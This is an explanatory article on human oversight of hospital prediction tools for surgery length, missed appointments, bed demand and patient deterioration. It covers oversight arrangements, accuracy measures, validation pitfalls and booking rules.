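# Human oversight of AI for hospital scheduling and event prediction

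## What hospital scheduling and event-prediction tools do

Hospitals use predictive software to estimate how long an operation will last, which patients will miss an appointment, how many beds the wards will need and which inpatients are about to become dangerously ill. Staff or other software then use the estimates to assign operating rooms, appointments, beds and attention. Human oversight of these tools means the arrangements that let people check the estimates, change them, or stop the hospital from acting on them.

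A scheduling model makes predictions that a hospital uses to allot appointments, operating room time, staff or beds. An event-prediction model estimates the chance of an event within a set time, such as a cardiac arrest in the next day. Some tools do both. For example, a clinic may use a model that predicts missed appointments to decide which slots to double-book. Nearly all of these tools use data from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient record system, and the company that sells the EHR often supplies the model too. The typical tool takes in a table of facts about a patient or a booking and outputs one number.

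### The main kinds of tool

An operating room takes patients one after another, so whoever schedules the day needs an expected length for each case. That estimate usually comes from the surgeon, a scheduling assistant or an average of past cases in the EHR. Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model*, trained a machine learning model to make the estimate instead, using 46,767 past operations at a University of Pennsylvania hospital. The model predicts the preparation time in the room, the length of the operation and the time until the patient leaves, then adds them up. It uses information recorded at least a day ahead, such as the patient's age and illnesses, the planned procedures and the surgeon's recent workload. The same estimates also give the expected delay for each later patient on the list.

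Rare operations are hard to schedule from past data. About 22% of the Pennsylvania cases had no usable history, so the model used rule-of-thumb times that staff had assigned to each procedure. *Percentages of Surgical Procedure Combinations That Were Performed Just Once or Twice*, a 2026 study of Florida hospitals and surgery centres, argues that because of such cases, machine learning on past data alone is generally not an effective way to schedule surgery in advance.

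Outpatient clinics lose appointments when patients do not come ("no-shows") or cancel too late for anyone else to take the slot. In Utrecht University's *New AI Lab to improve the efficiency of clinical operations*, a data scientist at UMC Utrecht, a Dutch university hospital, says each missed appointment wastes capacity and delays another patient's care. The hospital's model uses factors such as the time and day of the appointment, how long ago the clinic booked it, how many other appointments the patient has and the patient's age, according to UMC Utrecht's *AI Applications in use*. Clinics can use the predicted risk to decide whom to phone or when to book two patients into one slot. These predictions are attractive partly because the risk is concentrated in a minority of visits. At a joint-replacement clinic, Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu found in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty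 Clinic No-Shows* that the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk included about 60% of missed visits.

Models of admissions and bed demand mostly forecast totals for a ward or a whole hospital. One English tool uses past admissions, the day of the week and temperature forecasts to predict how many people will come to accident and emergency (A&E) departments over the coming days and weeks. Managers use it to plan shifts and bed space, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* (December 2025). Other models forecast discharges. In *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* (2025), Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues predicted how many inpatients would go home, so that a hospital could act before admitted emergency patients started queueing for a ward bed.

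Hospitals also use such forecasts to set staffing, and the aim may be to save money, so anyone who approves one of these tools should ask what it minimises. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, a 2026 essay on nurse staffing, cites a large emergency department where the main reported result of prediction-driven staffing was a lower hourly nursing cost, with no measurable harm to patient flow.

Deterioration models estimate which inpatients are at risk of intensive care transfer, cardiac arrest or death. The simplest is a points system that a nurse can work out on paper. The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), standard across the National Health Service (NHS) in England, scores vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate to give a total from 0 to 20. eCARTv5, a machine learning model, also uses laboratory results and other parts of the patient's record to predict transfer to intensive care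 or death in the next 24 hours. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports that its developers trained the model on 901,491 admissions. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports that abnormal signs tend to appear about 24 hours before the transfer or death, and that staff sometimes overlook them.

### One operating day, from data to patient

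Hospital scheduling and event-prediction tools use records to make predictions. A decision rule, which is a threshold, formula or optimisation program, then turns each prediction into an action. A person is usually involved before the action affects the patient. The following example of a day in one operating room is invented, but its details are typical.

On Monday the EHR holds bookings for three patients. A model uses these data to predict that their operations will take 150, 180 and 120 minutes. The decision rule is to start at 8:00, leave 30 minutes between cases for cleaning, and accept the list if it ends before the staff go home at 17:00. The list ends at 16:30, so the software accepts it. This is the first point at which a person can step in. The surgeon may know that the first patient has unrecorded scarring from an earlier operation, and ask the scheduler to allow more time. That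 would be an override, which is a person's decision to replace or ignore the tool's output, but nobody makes one on this Monday.

On Tuesday the first operation takes 215 minutes, more than an hour longer than estimated. At the Pennsylvania hospital, the EHR's estimates were more than an hour too short in 13.8% of cases, and the new model's were in 9.7%. Because of Tuesday's overrun, the second patient enters the room at 12:05 instead of 11:00. The third operation cannot start before 15:35 and would finish at 17:35.

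That third patient has eaten nothing since the night before and has another hour to wait. Fasting this long is unpleasant for most people and risky for some, such as those with diabetes. The coordinator who runs the operating rooms can move the case to another room, ask the anaesthetist whether the patient may drink, keep the team late, or cancel. Keeping the team late tires the staff. *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion* (2026) lists fatigue and congestion in emergency channels among the effects of underestimating how long surgery will take. If the coordinator cancels, the patient has fasted all day for nothing and still needs the operation.

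The second patient turns out to need an intensive care bed that nobody reserved. *Development of a machine learning model*, a 2026 study at a large NHS trust (a public hospital group), found that only 51% of cases had an intensive care request on file before the day of surgery, and that 13% of intensive care admissions after planned surgery were unplanned. With no bed free, the patient stays in a recovery space that the next patient needs, so the next patient may have to stay in the operating room after surgery. A bed manager could have stepped in on Monday, and it is not clear that a model would have done better. The study's model improved on existing planning at two sites, by roughly one fewer wrong daily forecast every three days, but did worse at a third site.

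By evening the first patient is on a ward. A nurse enters the vital signs and the software calculates the NEWS2 score. Under the decision rule described in *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, a score of 7 or more requires an urgent review by a senior clinician. But several patients have arrived from surgery late and at the same time, so the nurse takes the readings an hour late, which delays the score by an hour too. A scheduling error can therefore lead to a missed escalation, a failure to call for more senior help in time. *Development and Validation of a NEWS2-Enhanced Multivariable Prediction Model for Clinical Deterioration* (2025) lists unplanned intensive care, a longer stay and death as possible results of late detection. The nurse is also the last person who can step in, and can call for help whenever a patient looks wrong, whatever the score.

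### Four forms of oversight

"Human in the loop" can describe a clinician who approves every output or one who glances at two alerts a week. Asking what happens if the person does nothing helps distinguish these kinds of oversight.

With some tools, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. According to the UK government, AI-drafted discharge summaries in England work this way, and clinicians keep final control over the content. The approver has a chance to catch any error visible on the screen or in the patient. This check can become less reliable when there are many outputs to review. Someone who has accepted fifty sound predictions in a row may approve the next one without checking it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, makes that more likely.

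When a person may override the tool, its output takes effect unless someone objects. The Monday list in the example worked this way, and the surgeon's silence counted as consent. This arrangement takes far less staff time, but it works only if someone has a reason to check the output, knows something that isn't in the record, and has the authority to change the booking.

In a third arrangement, software handles routine cases and people review the exceptions that a rule picks out. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this at an English NHS trust in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*. A bought-in model gave each appointment a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of non-attendance, and the booking report sorted patients into low, medium and high risk. Clerical staff then phoned the patients, starting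 with the high-risk group. The trust chose the cut-offs partly so that the high-risk list would be a suitable length.

Staff often did not make the calls. In the first phase, staff at nine clinics phoned between 3% and 39% of the patients they could have phoned. Many were unsure whom to call, when, or how many times, and one wrote notes on scrap paper because the new screen was confusing. At a clinic that joined later, 47% of high-risk patients got no call. Even if staff made every call, reviewing only the patients the model flags would miss those it wrongly placed in the low-risk group.

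The last form is audit, in which a person only examines results afterwards. Most US hospitals with predictive AI report doing this for at least some of their models. An auditor can find a pattern that no one would notice on the day, such as a model that always allows one surgeon too little time. By then, patients in the sample have already gone through long fasts or had their operations cancelled. Hospitals can combine the forms, for instance by letting schedulers override case lengths and auditing the errors each month.

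### Four measures of accuracy

Mean absolute error suits predictions of a quantity, such as an operation's length in minutes. It is the average size of the gap between predicted and actual values, counting overruns and early finishes alike. If three operations miss their predicted lengths by 30, 10 and 20 minutes, the mean absolute error is 20 minutes. Because the measure ignores direction, it can hide delays that build up over the day. If three consecutive operations each overrun by 20 minutes, the error is also 20 minutes, but the third patient starts 40 minutes late. A mixture of overruns and early finishes would partly cancel out. When Rosenthal and colleagues tested their model on 8,728 later operations, its mean absolute error was 39.6 minutes, compared with 51.8 minutes for the EHR's estimates.

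Event-prediction models are often judged by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients who deteriorate have scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and three who stay well have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a patient who deteriorates with one who stays well. The model ranks five of those pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on how the patients are ranked. *From prediction to practice* (2026) reports that a model of missed MRI appointments had an AUROC of 0.65 on past data and 0.61 in live use, both closer to guessing than to perfect.

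Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. If a tool raises alerts on 80 patients and 16 of them deteriorate, the value is 16/80, or 20%. The other 64 alerts are false alarms that staff still had to respond to. The value doesn't account for patients who deteriorated without an alert.

Whether a deterioration score uses AI is a poor guide for buyers to how well it works. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six such scores across 362,926 hospital encounters. NEWS, the simple points system that preceded NEWS2, had positive predictive values at least 20% higher than those of the Epic Deterioration Index, an AI score from the leading US medical-record company. The values for eCART, also an AI model, were more than 60% higher than Epic's. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 1 hour for the Epic score, 8 hours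 for NEWS and 11 hours for eCART.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event happens. If 100 patients each have a predicted 30% chance of missing their appointment, about 30 should miss it. If only 15 do, the predictions are twice too high, and a clinic that double-books based on them will have a crowded waiting room. A model can rank patients by risk well and still be badly calibrated. Predicted durations can be checked the same way. The Pennsylvania model's and the EHR's estimates were both slightly too high for short operations and too low for long ones, so a list of long operations scheduled with either would tend to finish late.

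### How many hospitals use them

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their EHR, up from 66% in 2023, according to the federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Among those hospitals, the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%, which works out to about 48% of all hospitals in 2024. The survey's examples of scheduling were predicting no-shows and "block utilization", meaning how fully surgeons use the operating time reserved for them.

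*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of all hospitals in the 2025 survey used predictive AI, 53% used AI for scheduling and 70% used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illnesses. The newer survey also asked about AI outside the EHR, and its analysts counted "don't know" answers as non-use, whereas the earlier brief excluded them. Because of these differences, the change from 71% to 69% should not be read as a decline in predictive AI, and the change from about 48% to 53% may not reflect real growth in scheduling use.

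Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 86% of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Among the hospitals that used it, 80% had models from their EHR supplier, so in many hospitals the people responsible for oversight are checking models they did not build.

Data from elsewhere are more limited. A World Health Organization survey of 50 countries in Europe and Central Asia found that 32 used AI for diagnosis, while countries were still exploring uses such as administrative tasks and workforce planning (Euronews, 2025). A 2025 survey of Dutch hospitals found that most AI projects were still small, but operational uses were becoming more common (ICT&health, *AI readiness Dutch hospitals still in infancy, but focus grows*, 2025). In England, the A&E forecasting tool had 170 monthly active users across 50 NHS organisations in December 2025,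 an average of between three and four per organisation. In January 2026, a health minister was asked how many A&E departments had AI tools for triage or patient flow and replied that the government did not know (Parallel Parliament, *Accident and Emergency Departments*, 2026).

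## Building and validating a model of procedure length and delay

A hospital building a model of case length must decide exactly what the model will predict, what information it may use, which existing estimate it has to beat, and which cases to test it on. Mistakes in these decisions are easy to miss because most of them make the reported error smaller than the error in daily use.

### Defining the target

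The length of an operation can mean the time from the first incision to the last stitch, or the total time the patient spends in the operating room. In the Pennsylvania data that Rosenthal and colleagues used, the median times were 39 minutes in the room before surgery, 83 minutes in surgery and 17 minutes in the room afterwards. A scheduler who booked rooms using predictions of incision-to-closure time would reserve almost an hour too little for a typical case.

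Room entry to exit is therefore the better target for scheduling, but not every study uses it. Störrle and Hort (2025), in *A Small Dataset May Go a Long Way*, predicted the time from incision to final suture at a Munich university hospital. *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion* measures duration from the start of anaesthesia until the child leaves the room. Two models' errors are directly comparable only if both models predict the same interval.

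People record the times by pressing a button or typing in an entry, sometimes well after the event. Rosenthal and colleagues dropped about 6% of cases because the recorded times were illogical. In Munich, clinicians helped identify 812 records that were clearly wrong, such as anaesthesia that started after the operation or operations that lasted several days. Only about 70% of the Munich records had usable times for both incision and suture.

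Filters like these only remove impossible values. If a nurse always logs the patient's exit ten minutes late, after settling the patient in recovery, every record looks plausible and the model will add ten minutes to every case. Testing won't reveal the problem because the test cases contain the same error, so someone has to check a sample of records by hand. *Machine Learning for the Prediction of Procedural Case Durations* (Kendale, 2023) used records from 13 US hospitals in a research group that reviews at least five cases per hospital each month.

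Cleaning can also remove valid data. Störrle and Hort discarded durations far outside the usual range before they split the data into training and test sets. Some of those durations probably came from real operations that ran very long, the kind that disrupt a day's schedule, and neither set included them.

### Using only what staff know at booking

Time leakage happens when a model's training data include facts that nobody would have at the moment of prediction. For example, surgeons order more blood when an operation is difficult, and difficult operations take longer. A model with access to transfusion records would therefore look accurate on past cases, but those records are empty when an operation is booked. For this reason, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Spine Surgery Duration*, left transfusions out of their models of 3,376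 operations at a Korean hospital. The timing of a fact matters more than its type. One study in *Machine learning models to predict surgical case duration*, a 2023 review, found that transfusions in the 72 hours before surgery were among its model's most important inputs, and a model that runs the evening before could use those without leakage.

Leaving out information that becomes available only after scheduling may barely reduce a model's accuracy. Ko and colleagues built one version of their model with the 90 inputs available at scheduling and another with 133, including the anaesthetic drugs, the anaesthesia staff and the start time. Both explained about 62% of the variation in procedure length. Kendale's model had a mean absolute error of 34 minutes whether it used data from booking, from the patient's arrival in the room or from incision.

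The name of the procedure can leak information too. In Kendale's data, it was sometimes the operation the surgeon booked and sometimes the one the surgeon performed. The word "free" was one of the most influential inputs, probably because of "free flap" surgery, a long procedure in which surgeons move tissue from one part of the body to another. If a surgeon decides on a flap at the last minute and a clerk updates the record, the training data will show the flap as if it had been booked. The true error at booking may therefore be somewhat higher than 34 minutes. Past averages leak in a similar way if they include the case in question or later ones. Kendale avoided this by calculating them only from earlier months.

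"Known in advance" also has to mean known by a specific date. The Pennsylvania model's cut-off is a day before surgery, which is too late for a hospital that fixes its lists weeks ahead, when the room or the patient's condition may still change. A reviewer can ask for a list of every input that shows who enters it and when, and for a test on records as they stood when the scheduler would have seen the prediction. A reviewer is unlikely to find leakage by reading the model's outputs one by one.

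### Choosing what the model has to beat

How much a model improves on current practice depends on how good that practice is, and hospitals often use crude estimates. The hospital in *An Ensemble Learning Approach to Improving Prediction of Case Duration* used the mean duration of the last three times staff did the procedure, and the surgeon could change that estimate. *Improving preoperative prediction of surgery duration* (Riahi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes hospitals that average only five past cases. In Munich, staff usually planned operations in multiples of 15 minutes, and more than 60% of operations differed from their planned length by over 20%.

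Störrle and Hort grouped the Munich operations by similar descriptions and took the average length of each group. These averages were more accurate than the manual plans and about as accurate as more complex models. This is a company result, since both work for the software firm QAware and the data came from Sqior, which supplies the hospital's information system. Any hospital can still repeat the test cheaply, and a complex model is not worth buying if it can't beat the average for similar operations.

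The comparison should also be fair to the human estimate. In *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model*, Jiao and Kannampallil (2024) used past cases to correct any steady bias in the scheduled times before comparing the schedule with their model. Without this step, much of a model's advantage can come from correcting a bias that a scheduler could correct by adding ten minutes.

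In the Korean study, the best model's mean absolute error was 20 minutes lower than the surgeons'. However, the surgeon's estimate was one of the model's inputs, so the result supports combining the two rather than replacing the surgeon. The Pennsylvania study compared its model with the EHR's automatic estimate, so it doesn't show whether the model would beat an experienced scheduler who adjusts that estimate.

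Vendors' percentages should be interpreted with care. *Automatic Surgery and Anesthesia Emergence Duration Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* reports that one tool, which Kendale describes as proprietary, improved on the EHR by 7 minutes per case across 990 operations, and cut "overall scheduling inaccuracy" by 70%. The figure in minutes is much easier to use than the percentage when planning a day.

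### Training the model

Most recent models of case length use boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the surgeon's past average exceeds two hours, and gives each resulting group one predicted length. Boosting starts with a rough prediction for every case, builds a small tree to predict the remaining errors, adds part of that correction to the prediction, and repeats. Kendale's final model added up the corrections from 500 trees, each at most five questions deep.

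The most important input is usually an average of past cases, and the team has to decide which past cases count. Rosenthal and colleagues looked for operations in the previous two years with the same procedure codes. They preferred cases by the same surgeon at the same hospital, then by the same surgeon anywhere, then by anyone at that hospital, and finally any match. They used the first group with at least five cases. If no group had five, they used the staff's rule-of-thumb times.

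A team also has to choose which errors the training should penalise most. Suppose an operation takes 100 minutes nine times out of ten and 250 minutes the tenth time. Predicting 100 minutes gives the smallest mean absolute error, but the average length is 115, so three such operations would be predicted to take 300 minutes in total and would take 345 on average. Root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, penalises large misses more and is smallest when the prediction is 115. Rosenthal and colleagues chose their model by RMSE, which was 61.0 minutes, compared with 91.0 for the EHR. Kendale used mean absolute error to decide when to stop training, and operations in the test set ran longer than predicted 58% of the time.

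A stacked model combines the outputs of several models and weights each by how well it did on cases outside its training data. It seems to be only slightly more accurate than boosted trees alone. Kendale's stacked model had an error of 33 minutes, compared with 34 for boosted trees, and Kendale kept the boosted trees because it is easier to show which inputs drove each of their predictions. Seeing those inputs can help a room manager notice when an estimate is out of date. For example, if the word "free" in "free flap" added two hours and the surgeon has since decided not to do the flap, the manager knows that the estimate is too long.

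### Testing on later dates and at other hospitals

A hospital will use the model on future patients, so the test cases should come from after the training period. Rosenthal and colleagues trained their model on operations from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on operations from the first four months of 2024. Ko and colleagues drew their test cases at random from the same decade as their training cases, so their test can't show whether the model would stay accurate after surgeons leave or techniques change.

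External validation, which means testing on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, is a harder test. Kendale held back 159,720 procedures from one hospital. The model's error rose from 34 minutes to 38 there, while the error of a simple estimate from the surgeon's past times rose from 43 to 48, so the model was still more accurate. Many developers skip this step. *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management*, a 2024 review, lists models trained on 14,345 and 81,248 cases at single hospitals with no external validation. Rosenthal and colleagues report that their models matched or beat current scheduling accuracy at four of the five hospitals in their system, but were less accurate at the fifth.

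Pooling hospitals' results can hide this kind of failure. Kabata, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration*, built a stacked model with data from two Japanese hospitals and left out surgeons' identities so that it would work elsewhere. They repeatedly trained it without one year of one hospital's data and then tested it on that year. The calibration slope, ideally 1, was 1.01 across both hospitals, but between 1.13 and 1.16 at Nishinomiya and between 0.79 and 0.83 at Kobe.

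Based on the published figures, operations that the model predicted would take 60 minutes typically took about 45 minutes at Nishinomiya in 2022 and about 76 minutes at Kobe in 2023. These opposite errors cancelled out in the pooled result. The model did well in a later test on cases from 2024, but 93% of those came from Kobe, so the test provides little evidence about its accuracy at Nishinomiya. Anyone approving a model for several sites should ask for each site's results separately.

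### Updating predictions during surgery

Some models revise the estimate during the operation. Jiao and Kannampallil's model made a new prediction every minute from the drugs, the vital signs and events such as the insertion of a breathing tube. They tested it for ten months at four US hospitals in a silent trial, which uses live data but hides the output from staff. Across 62,142 procedures, its average error score was 27.2 minutes, compared with 51.7 for the corrected schedule. The score equals the absolute error when a forecast is a single number, and it also works for forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of lengths.

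The 27.2-minute error can't be compared with those of booking models because it includes predictions made shortly before the end, when signs such as the patient breathing unaided make the answer fairly obvious. The silent trial also revealed practical problems that testing on past records would have missed. Data reached the model about three minutes late, the system captured only 74% of anaesthetics, and the live feed lacked the surgeon's identity, which earlier versions had used.

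These models come too late to improve the booking, but they can help staff decide when to send for the next patient. Wijekoon, Das and colleagues (2024) give this as one purpose of PitRSDNet, a model that estimates the time remaining in pituitary surgery from the sequence of surgical steps.

### Language models that retrieve past cases

*PREBA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses general language models without retraining them. For each new case, it searches the hospital's records for similar operations, giving more weight to the features that vary most between cases. It then filters the results by department, planned operation and surgical grade, and keeps eight. The language model receives these eight cases with their actual lengths, plus summary figures such as the median and range for that type of operation, and predicts the new operation's length five times. The software then takes a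 weighted average of the predictions and the historical median, with the median counting for about 11% to 19%, depending on how many past cases match. For a 57-year-old man having his thyroid removed, the retrieved operations had taken 115 to 150 minutes. PREBA predicted 130 minutes, and the operation took 120.

At a hospital in Yunnan, China, retrieving past cases with PREBA reduced the mean absolute error of the language model Qwen3-8B from 59.9 minutes to 35.8. PREBA also had lower errors than boosted trees on two other datasets, with 27.9 minutes compared with 31.2 at another Chinese hospital and 68.1 compared with 75.1 at a Californian one. But the boosted trees received the name of the operation only as an arbitrary number, and their inputs did not include the past averages that greatly improved the Pennsylvania model and Kendale's. Averaging the retrieved cases without a language model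 gave errors of 29.6 and 71.0 minutes, so most of the accuracy came from finding good matches. These language models were small, and a version of Qwen3 with four times as many parameters reduced PREBA's errors to 27.5 and 65.2 minutes.

A scheduler who reads the retrieved cases may notice, for example, that none of those patients had scarring from earlier surgery. The similarity scores are less helpful, since among the 5% of predictions with the largest errors, between 20% and 34% had matches at least as similar as the median case's. Past cases are also misleading when an operation differs sharply from them. For such operations, averaging the prediction with the historical median increased the error by up to 1.6%.

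| Study | Test cases | Model's error (minutes) | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Later cases, same hospital | 39.6 | 51.8, EHR estimate |
| Kendale | Random sample, same hospitals | 34 | 43, surgeon's past times |
| Kendale | One unseen hospital | 38 | 48, surgeon's past times |
| Wu and colleagues | Chinese hospital | 27.9 | 31.2, boosted trees |
| Wu and colleagues | Californian hospital | 68.1 | 75.1, boosted trees |
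| Jiao and Kannampallil | Later cases, during surgery | 27.2 | 51.7, corrected schedule |

Each row is only a fair comparison within itself. Hospitals that do longer and more varied operations have larger errors with any method.

### Rare procedures and the surgeon's estimate

In *Percentages of Surgical Procedure Combinations That Were Performed Just Once or Twice*, Dexter, Fahy and Epstein examined how often Florida hospitals repeat the same operation, counting each distinct combination of procedures as one type. In 2024, about 44% of hospital cases were of types that the hospital did only once or twice in the quarter. The share was 55% for inpatient surgery and 18% at freestanding surgery centres, which do more routine work. Most lists contain more than one case, which raises the chance that a list includes a rare one. If each of two cases independently has a 44% chance of being rare,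 69% of such lists will include at least one.

Rosenthal and colleagues searched two years of past cases, so even a procedure done once a quarter could have some history. For the 22% of operations that lacked enough past cases, their model's estimate was within 30 minutes of the actual time in 35%, compared with 29% for the EHR. The model underestimated the time by more than an hour in 23% of these operations, compared with 37% for the EHR. These operations accounted for over half of the model's total reduction in error. Machine learning can therefore help with rare procedures, but 35% is a low success rate, and the model also used rule-of-thumb times based on human judgement.

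Dexter and colleagues recommend using that judgement directly, through a Bayesian estimate. This treats the surgeon's estimate as if it were worth a certain number of past cases, written τ (tau). If there are n real past cases, then in its simplest form:

estimate = (τ × surgeon's estimate + n × average of past cases) ÷ (τ + n)

Suppose τ is 3, the surgeon expects 180 minutes and the only past case took 240. The surgeon's estimate gets a weight of 3/4, and the result is 195 minutes. With twelve past cases averaging 240 minutes, the surgeon's weight falls to 3/15, or 1/5, and the result is 228. With no past cases, the result is the surgeon's 180.

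The formula stops one unusual case from dominating the estimate, and it lets a reviewer see how much of the result depends on one person's opinion. It doesn't correct for a surgeon who always books too little time. If this surgeon's operations usually take 20% longer than estimated, the team should raise the 180-minute estimate to 216 minutes before combining it with past cases.

### How delay builds up

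Dexter and colleagues measure the delay to a case as the number of minutes the patient enters the room late, and count an early start as zero. Suppose one room has three cases with no spare time between them. Each predicted length has an independent error with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, so about two thirds of cases last within 30 minutes of their predicted length. The start of the third case depends on the first two errors. The variances of independent errors add, so the error in the third start time has a standard deviation of √(30² + 30²), or about 42 minutes. For the time the third case ends, the standard deviation is about 52 minutes.

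Now suppose that the model also underestimates every case by 10 minutes. This constant error adds up in full from case to case, so the third case starts 20 minutes late on average and the list ends 30 minutes late. The mean absolute error hardly changes, rising from 24 minutes to 25 if the errors follow a bell curve. Anyone approving a model should also ask for the average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other, because it would reveal the problem by going from 0 to 10 minutes.

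This arithmetic assumes that the next case can start as soon as the room is free, and often it can't. If the first case ends 30 minutes early, the second patient may not be ready or the surgeon may be busy elsewhere, so the room stands empty. But if it ends 30 minutes late, the second patient has to wait. When no case can start early, the third patient waits an average of 20 minutes even if the predictions are right on average. With the 10-minute underestimate, the average wait is 32 minutes.

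The errors may not be independent either. One surgeon often does the whole list, and whatever slows the first case, such as a new assistant, may slow the second. If the two errors were always identical, the third start would be off by 60 minutes instead of 42.

Better predictions remove only part of this delay, because two operations with the same description still take different times. Dexter and colleagues cite earlier work in which basing each estimate on 39 past cases instead of 1 reduced the average delay by only 4 minutes. Hospitals can absorb some of the remaining variation by booking extra time. They need a trial to find out whether patients wait less.

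### Errors that an average hides

Prediction errors are much larger for long operations than for short ones. Kendale's model had a mean absolute error of 34 minutes overall but 24 minutes for procedures under three hours. This implies an error of roughly 70 minutes for the longer procedures, which were about a fifth of all cases. A hospital that does mostly short procedures could report a low average error while its longest lists regularly overrun.

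Predictions are also less reliable for new surgeons, because the models depend heavily on the surgeon's identity. It was the most influential input in all four of Ko and colleagues' models, accounting for 25% to 42% of the total influence. The Pennsylvania model includes an individual identifier only for surgeons with more than 100 cases in the training data, so its predictions for someone who has just joined rest mostly on how long other surgeons take. A scheduler may well know that the new surgeon is slower, and can allow more time until the training data include enough of that surgeon's cases.

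A model's reported accuracy may not cover rare procedures. Ko and colleagues excluded any type of operation that the hospital had done fewer than 50 times, which removed 9.3% of cases.

Emergencies are often too few to affect a model's average error much, so they need to be checked separately. At the Pennsylvania hospital, about 7% of operations were not planned in advance. If the error were 40 minutes for planned operations and 80 for emergencies, the average would be only about 43. Rosenthal and colleagues checked the unplanned operations separately and found that the model's performance was stable. Kabata and colleagues left emergencies out.

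## Turning predictions into appointments, room time and beds

Two hospitals can use the same accurate prediction and get very different results if they use different decision rules to turn it into a booking. Suppose a model predicts that an operation will take 120 minutes. One hospital books 107 minutes, so its rooms are rarely empty but its staff often go home late. The other books 145 minutes, so most patients start on time but fewer have surgery each week. Each rule contains a judgement about how bad an overrun is compared with an empty room. If nobody at the hospital has made that judgement, the software's default setting determines the trade-off.

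### How long to book

Let F(Q) be the chance that an operation finishes within Q minutes, and consider booking one minute more than Q. If the operation finishes in time, the extra minute is wasted, so its expected cost is F(Q) times the cost of an idle minute. If the operation runs longer, the extra minute saves a minute of overtime, so the expected saving is 1 − F(Q) times the cost of an overtime minute. It is worth adding minutes until the two are equal, which happens when:

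F(Q) = overtime cost ÷ (overtime cost + idle cost)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule because a newspaper seller can use the same reasoning to decide how many copies to buy. If an overtime minute costs twice as much as an idle one, F(Q) is 2/3, so the hospital should book the 67th percentile of the predicted lengths. If an operation's predicted length follows a bell curve with a mean of 120 minutes and a standard deviation of 30, the 67th percentile is 120 + 0.43 × 30, or about 133 minutes.

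| Cost of an overtime minute, relative to an idle one | Percentile to book | Minutes to book |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 33rd | 107 |
| Equal | 50th | 120 |
| 1.5 times | 60th | 128 |
| Twice | 67th | 133 |
| 4 times | 80th | 145 |

The rule needs the spread of likely lengths as well as the average. The 67th percentile is 146 minutes if the standard deviation is 60 minutes instead of 30, and 124 minutes if it is 10. If a model outputs only one number per case, the hospital can't apply this rule unless it estimates the spread separately, such as from the model's past errors on similar cases. Operations usually have a longer tail of late finishes than a bell curve allows, but using a skewed curve with the same mean and standard deviation changes the result only slightly, to about 129 minutes.

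The ratio of two is common. Epstein, Dexter and colleagues (2025), in *Limited National Potential for Reducing Anesthesia Clinician Staffing for Cataract Surgery*, counted 1.5 for overtime pay and 0.5 for the cost of replacing staff who leave because of unwanted late work. They also tested ratios of 1.5 and 4, using the higher one for facilities that particularly want to avoid running late. These costs all fall on the hospital or its staff, so the ratio leaves out the effects on patients, such as fasting all day, unless someone adds them.

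Epstein and colleagues apply the rule to the total hours of a list rather than to each operation. If a room has three operations like the one above, booking each at its 67th percentile reserves about 399 minutes. But independent errors partly cancel out, so the list's total has the standard deviation of 52 minutes worked out earlier, and its 67th percentile is only about 382 minutes. Padding every case therefore reserves 17 minutes more than the overtime costs justify. A hospital may still want the padding so that the second and third patients wait less, but then it should include their waiting separately in the calculation.

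Some departments have the opposite priority. *A discrete event simulation approach for reserving capacity for emergency patients* sets the idle cost of radiology equipment at twice the overtime cost, because managers generally prefer paying for overtime to leaving scanners unused. With that ratio, the 120-minute operation would be booked for 107 minutes, and two thirds of such operations would overrun. An overseer who didn't know the ratio might blame the overruns on the prediction model, even if it was accurate.

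### Working out a hospital's priorities from its bookings

A hospital's bookings imply a ratio between the cost of idle time and the cost of overrun, even if nobody has written it down. Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, tried to estimate this ratio from 258 heart operations at one hospital. Staff had reserved an average of 338 minutes per operation, but the operations took an average of 367. About 60% of single-procedure operations overran, as did 75% of those with several procedures. If the forecasts behind these bookings were unbiased, the hospital was treating an idle minute as about 60% more costly than a minute of overrun.

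Another possible explanation is that surgeons give low estimates, through overconfidence or to fit their cases into the time they have. When Olivares and colleagues assumed that forecasts were 20% too low, in line with earlier research, the same bookings implied that overruns cost about twice as much as idle time. It isn't possible to tell from the bookings alone which explanation is right. Emergencies overran less often than other cases (54% compared with 64%), which is a clue that forecasts are biased, because surgeons have less reason to understate the length of an emergency that will get a room anyway.

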